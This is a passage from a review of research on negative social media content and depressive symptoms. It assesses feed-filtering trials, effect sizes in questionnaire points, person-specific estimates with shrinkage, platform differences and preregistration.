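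The remaining possibility is that the content does not affect how people feel over weeks. To distinguish this from a treatment that changed exposure too little, researchers would have to record exposure on all of a person's devices and show that it changed a great deal while well-being did not. None of these trials did so.

The Warwick trial is stronger evidence that hiding toxic posts on a computer does not relieve depression within six weeks, because its entire confidence interval is on the side of harm. However, it measured only the effect on people who read the posts, and the researchers stress that moderation also protects the targets of toxic posts.

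### Sad posts are a different treatment

None of the browser trials targeted sad, calm content, the kind most clearly linked to depressive symptoms in Kelly and colleagues' year of phone screenshots. A toxicity filter would hide "People like you are pathetic" but leave "Dad died this morning" in place. Hiding hostile posts also slightly increases the share of sad posts in what remains. The Warwick filter hid about 8% of all content, so sad posts that made up 10% of a feed before filtering would make up nearly 11% afterward.

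Facebook's 2012 experiment hid sad posts together with angry and anxious ones, and it measured the words users posted rather than their depressive symptoms. A direct test of whether sad posts affect those symptoms would need a classifier that separates sad from hostile posts, software that works on phones, and a symptom questionnaire before and after several weeks with the altered feed.

In such a trial, researchers could reasonably reduce sad content but could hardly ask depressed people to see more of it. Even a reduction might have a drawback of the kind Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe. For example, if the software hid a friend's post about her father's death, the user might miss the funeral.

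## How large the associations are and how much people differ

No trial has tested sad, calm content, so estimates of how strongly it relates to depressive symptoms come from observational studies. Most of the coefficients in these studies convert easily into questionnaire points.

### Coefficients in everyday terms

Kelly and Sharot's browsing studies found a correlation of about 0.13 between the negativity of the webpages people visited and their symptoms, so the two share less than 2% of their variance (0.13² ≈ 0.017). If both measures are normally distributed, about 54% of people whose browsing was more negative than the median would also have more symptoms than the median, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

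In the screenshot study by Kelly and colleagues, depression scores were 0.36 points higher for each unit by which content was more negative than usual, but a person's days typically varied by only about 0.76 units. That variation corresponded to a difference of about 0.27 points (0.76 × 0.36) on the 60-point CES-D (95% confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.5). The smallest change a participant can report is 1 point, such as sleeping badly on one or two days in the past week instead of none. One passage in the paper mentions a 10-item version of the questionnaire, but the methods section describes 20 items scored from 0 to 60.

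A change in content that lasts a whole fortnight might be associated with a larger difference in symptoms. If the researchers assigned each symptom score to every day it covered, as their standard errors suggest, and a third of the variation in content was between fortnights, a typical fortnight-long change would be associated with a difference of about half a point. That difference would reach a full point only if less than about 8% of the variation in content was between fortnights.

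The table compares this result with two others that researchers measured in questionnaire points.

| Comparison | Difference in depressive symptoms | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Phone content more negative than usual by a typical amount (Kelly and colleagues) | 0.3 points higher (0 to 60) | 0.5% |
| Coronavirus news on social media that day, at average childhood maltreatment (Price and colleagues) | 0.4 points higher (0 to 27) | 1.5% |
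| Six weeks with toxic posts hidden (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues) | 0.9 points higher (0 to 24) | 3.7% |

The table can't show which content matters most, because removing nearly every toxic post is a much larger change than ordinary variation in content. The last result is also in the opposite direction, with symptoms rising when people saw *less* hostile content.

### Changes that patients and clinicians would notice

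A study of older women during the pandemic, *Associations between longitudinal changes in sleep disturbance and depressive and anxiety symptoms*, treated a 10-point change on the CES-D as clinically meaningful. That is more than 30 times the difference associated with a typical fluctuation in phone content.

Clinical trials can set a stricter standard. In *Internet-Based, Culturally Sensitive, Problem-Solving Therapy for Turkish Migrants With Depression*, participants counted as recovered only if their final CES-D score was 16 or lower and they had improved by more than chance would plausibly explain. How much improvement that requires depends on how much scores normally fluctuate. Kelly and colleagues' participants typically varied around their own usual level by about 5.7 points, so two scores from one person would have to differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × 5.7 ≈ 16 points. This threshold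 is too strict for many purposes because it treats real ups and downs as noise.

In *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory*, Button, Kounali and colleagues (2015) compared changes in scores on another depression questionnaire with whether patients in three trials said they had improved. They also examined whether a change patients notice is better expressed in points or as a percentage of the starting score. If it is a percentage, a severely depressed person needs a larger drop in points than a mildly depressed one to feel better.

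These thresholds apply to one person, whereas 0.27 points is an average. If 3% of people gained 10 points and nobody else changed, the average would be 0.3. But Kelly and colleagues' estimates make that pattern unlikely. If slopes are normally distributed with their reported spread, only about one person in 40 has a slope steeper than −3.8. For someone with that slope, a typical swing would be associated with a difference of about 3 points. A model that assumes a normal distribution could still miss a few people with extreme reactions.

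### Whether small effects add up

Some researchers think small effects could grow over months. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, describe how a teenager might feel isolated after heavy social media use, go online more to find company and end up even more isolated. They also describe the opposite, in which a teenager who feels worse puts the phone down and sees friends again.

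The outcome depends on how much of each effect persists. Suppose a gloomier feed adds 0.3 points to someone's CES-D score every fortnight. The total eventually levels off at

0.3 ÷ (1 − share that persists to the next fortnight)

If half of the effect persists, the total never exceeds 0.6 points, and if 90% persists, it approaches 3 points. If none of it faded, the person would be 7.8 points worse after a year, which is close to a clinically meaningful change.

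Small effects may also matter because so many people use social media. Suppose 3% of people had a depression score of 15, and a gloomier feed added one point to the scores of three people in ten. About 9,000 people in every million would then reach 16, the usual threshold for notable symptoms, though few of them would notice a one-point change.

Both arguments assume that the content causes the symptoms. In *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media use and well-being?*, Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) consider the average association too close to zero to justify intervention. They also warn that researchers lack the theory to identify the important confounders that change over time. If events such as breakups and job losses explain a weak correlation, it isn't evidence that the content causes harm, even across millions of users. They accept that an average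 near zero could conceal benefits for some people and harm to others.

Each position needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Effects build up | A gap between randomly assigned groups that widens as months pass |
| People adapt | The same content having less effect in the sixth month than in the first |
| Effects cancel out | Repeated random changes to the same people's feeds, with some people consistently getting worse and others better |
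| Confounding explains the link | An association that disappears under random assignment or after adjustment for well-measured life events |

*From days to months* comes closest to testing accumulation. It related time on social media to stress in the 100-day diary of 479 adolescents that Janssen and colleagues also analyzed. The standardized coefficient was 0.03 from day to day, 0.05 over weeks, 0.07 over fortnights and 0.13 over months. At the monthly level, 73% of adolescents had higher stress when they used social media more, compared with 37% at the daily level.

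The paper's full title says that the effect accumulates, but averaging could also make the monthly correlation higher than the daily one. Suppose that 20% of the daily variation in both use and stress comes from slow changes, such as a month of exams, and that these slow parts correlate at 0.15. The rest of the variation is unrelated. The daily correlation is then 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. Over 30 days the unrelated variation mostly averages out, so slow changes make up 88% of what remains, and the correlation rises to 0.88 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13. These correlations match the reported daily and monthly figures, even though social media has no effect on stress in this example.

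A hundred days also cover only three full months, which provides very little information about any one adolescent. The study measured stress and time, so it can't show whether the effects of negative content on depressive symptoms accumulate. No study of content has shown that they do, and the Vermont diary study of pandemic news was too small to rule it out.

### Estimates for individual people

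To find out whether effects cancel out across people, researchers estimate the association separately for each person. These estimates are very noisy. With 100 diary entries, a standardized coefficient has a standard error of about 0.10, yet researchers in this field often count anything beyond ±0.05 as an effect. Even if social media affected nobody, about 31% of people would have a coefficient below −0.05 by chance and appear harmed, and another 31% would have one above 0.05 and appear helped.

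Multilevel models reduce this problem by pulling each estimate toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

shrunken estimate = average + weight × (person's own estimate − average)

weight = variance of true slopes ÷ (variance of true slopes + variance of errors)

Suppose the average slope is −0.08 and that both the true slopes and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. Each person's own estimate then gets a weight of one half, so a girl whose diary data alone give a slope of −0.30 has a shrunken estimate of −0.19. Across the sample, the standard deviation is 0.14 for the unadjusted estimates, which overstates how much people differ, and 0.07 for the shrunken ones, which understates it.

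In *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025) reanalyzed an earlier diary study of 63 adolescents. The original paper had reported that 46% felt better after passive social media use, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse, but it sorted people by the estimated association for each person and ignored the uncertainty in those estimates. When Vuorre and colleagues took the uncertainty into account, only one of the 63 had an association clearly large enough to notice. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive, which doesn't mean that social media left them unaffected.

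Vuorre and colleagues then used the model's average and estimated spread to calculate shares for the wider population. They estimated that 23% feel worse (95% interval 8% to 39%), more than twice the original figure. The increase is partly due to a slightly different cut-off, but also to shrinkage, which had narrowed the individual estimates. Their standard deviation was 0.27, while the model's estimate of the true spread was 0.42. The new percentages also have a weakness, because they assume a bell curve, which always places some people at both extremes.

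Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers, who worked on the original study, had already defended its approach against earlier criticism from Johannes and colleagues. In *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* (2024), they noted that their newer models can test whether each person's association is statistically significant. In one study, browsing was negatively associated with well-being for 20% of adolescents, but the association was significant for only 5%. For participants with fewer than 50 answers, they found that an association had to reach 0.20 to be significant, four times the usual cut-off.

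They also report that only 9% of individual estimates fell inside the 95% interval around the average, and take this as a sign that few people are close to average. This is weak evidence, because the interval shows how precisely they know the average. It narrows as the sample grows, so in a large enough sample it would exclude nearly everyone, even if people hardly differed.

### A hundred days of social media use

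The largest of these person-specific studies found far more negative associations than earlier ones had. van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, used the same 100-day diary as *From days to months*. Each day, the adolescents reported how long they had spent on their three favorite platforms, ideally by checking their phone's records, and rated their happiness, satisfaction with themselves and closeness to their friends from 0 to 100. The study did not measure whether the content they saw was positive or negative.

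The researchers classed each adolescent by whether more social media than usual went with better or worse ratings.

| Pattern across the three ratings | Share of adolescents |
|---|---|
| Worse on two or three, better on none | 59.5% |
| Worse on one, no change on the others | 12.7% |
| Better on some and worse on others | 13.6% |
| Better on two or three, worse on none | 5.0% |
| Better on one, no change on the others | 5.6% |
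| No change on any | 3.6% |

The changes behind these labels are small. Based on the variation the paper reports, an adolescent's daily use typically differed from their own average by about 97 minutes. An extra 97 minutes was associated with happiness about 1.2 points lower out of 100. The ±0.05 cut-off corresponds to about 0.75 points, so an adolescent could be classified as harmed because of a difference too small to feel.

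Shrinkage probably makes the harmed group look larger than it is, too. The average coefficient for happiness was −0.08, already past the cut-off for harm, and the model pulled adolescents with uninformative diaries toward that average. The 13.6% figure for mixed results is also uncertain, because a small error in one of three estimates can move someone into or out of that group.

An earlier three-week study of 387 adolescents, *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Well-Being* (2024), found that social media use was negatively associated with well-being in 28% of them and positively in 26%. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the choice of platforms could explain part of the difference between those findings and their own, since the earlier study covered Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp but not TikTok or YouTube. Their results differed sharply by platform.

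| Platform | Happiness (β) | Satisfaction with oneself (β) | Closeness to friends (β) | Worse on two or three ratings, better on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 71.0% |
| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.11 | 66.7% |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 51.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 7.5% |
| WhatsApp | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 5.0% |

On the three platforms with negative coefficients, ranking systems supply much of what people watch, while the other two are mainly for messaging friends. Upsetting or idealized videos could explain this pattern, but so could loneliness, if adolescents watch more YouTube on days when they don't hear from friends. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, notes that a footnote calls the paper descriptive, yet the paper concludes that social media contributes to mental health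 problems in most adolescents. The model adjusts for the previous day's ratings, but it relates use and mood on the same day and doesn't include that day's events.

Even a correct classification of someone as vulnerable to social media might not hold over time. Pouwels and colleagues estimated person-specific associations with social media use for 297 adolescents in two three-week diary studies six months apart. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.11 for well-being, 0.25 for self-esteem and 0.05 for closeness to friends, although the adolescents' average ratings of these outcomes were quite stable (correlations of 0.68 to 0.73). Only 3% had a negative association with well-being in both studies. Noise lowers such correlations, and the first COVID-19 lockdown, which fell between the studies, and slight changes to the questions about social media use may have lowered them further.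 Still, a school that used one three-week diary to identify "vulnerable" pupils would probably identify many different pupils six months later.

### People missing from the samples

These studies mostly recruited from the general population, so they provide little evidence about people with diagnosed depression. If 7 of Kelly and colleagues' 145 participants had been clinically depressed, and their association with negative content had been ten times the average, they would have accounted for about half of the overall result. But seven people would be too few to estimate the association reliably in that group.

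National Elf Service's *Young people with mental health conditions use social media differently* describes a 2025 study by Fassi and colleagues that compared adolescents with and without mental health conditions. The study also separated conditions such as anxiety and eating disorders, which often involve rumination and negative views of oneself, from conditions such as ADHD. Negative content in a feed may well affect these groups differently.

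The samples also limit how widely the results apply. Pouwels and colleagues recruited from one Dutch school, and the screenshot study left out people who stopped answering early, perhaps during a severe depressive episode.

### Preregistration and replication

A researcher with a year of screenshots can analyze them in many reasonable ways. They could score each day by its average, its variability or its share of very negative images, and relate that score to depression or anxiety. They could include all apps or only social media, use the whole fortnight or only the past week, and adjust for earlier symptoms or not. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 analyses. If no association were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. Tests on the same data overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but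 still far above 5%.

Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan in advance, which lets readers see whether they chose an analysis after looking at the results. Kelly and colleagues mention no preregistration, so readers have no plan to check the paper against, though that doesn't mean they searched for a significant result. van der Wal and colleagues preregistered their main analysis and added the comparison of platforms afterward to explain the unexpectedly high share of negative associations. Pouwels and colleagues registered their plan after collecting the data and switched to simpler models when the planned one failed to produce stable estimates. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues registered their trial of toxic posts but departed from the plan in places.

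Some findings have appeared in more than one sample. Kelly and Sharot found nearly the same correlation between negative browsing and symptoms in two groups, and three research teams have found that depressed people choose sad music more often than others do. Symptoms rose after toxic posts were hidden in both runs of the Warwick trial, though the same team conducted both. Person-specific studies consistently show that people differ, but their estimates of how many people social media harms vary widely.

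The screenshot study and the browsing studies don't replicate each other, although Kelly and colleagues write that their results "replicate and extend" the browsing studies. The browsing studies mainly compared symptoms between people, and the screenshot study found no clear association of that kind. Its own result concerns changes within a person, and the browsing studies didn't measure arousal.
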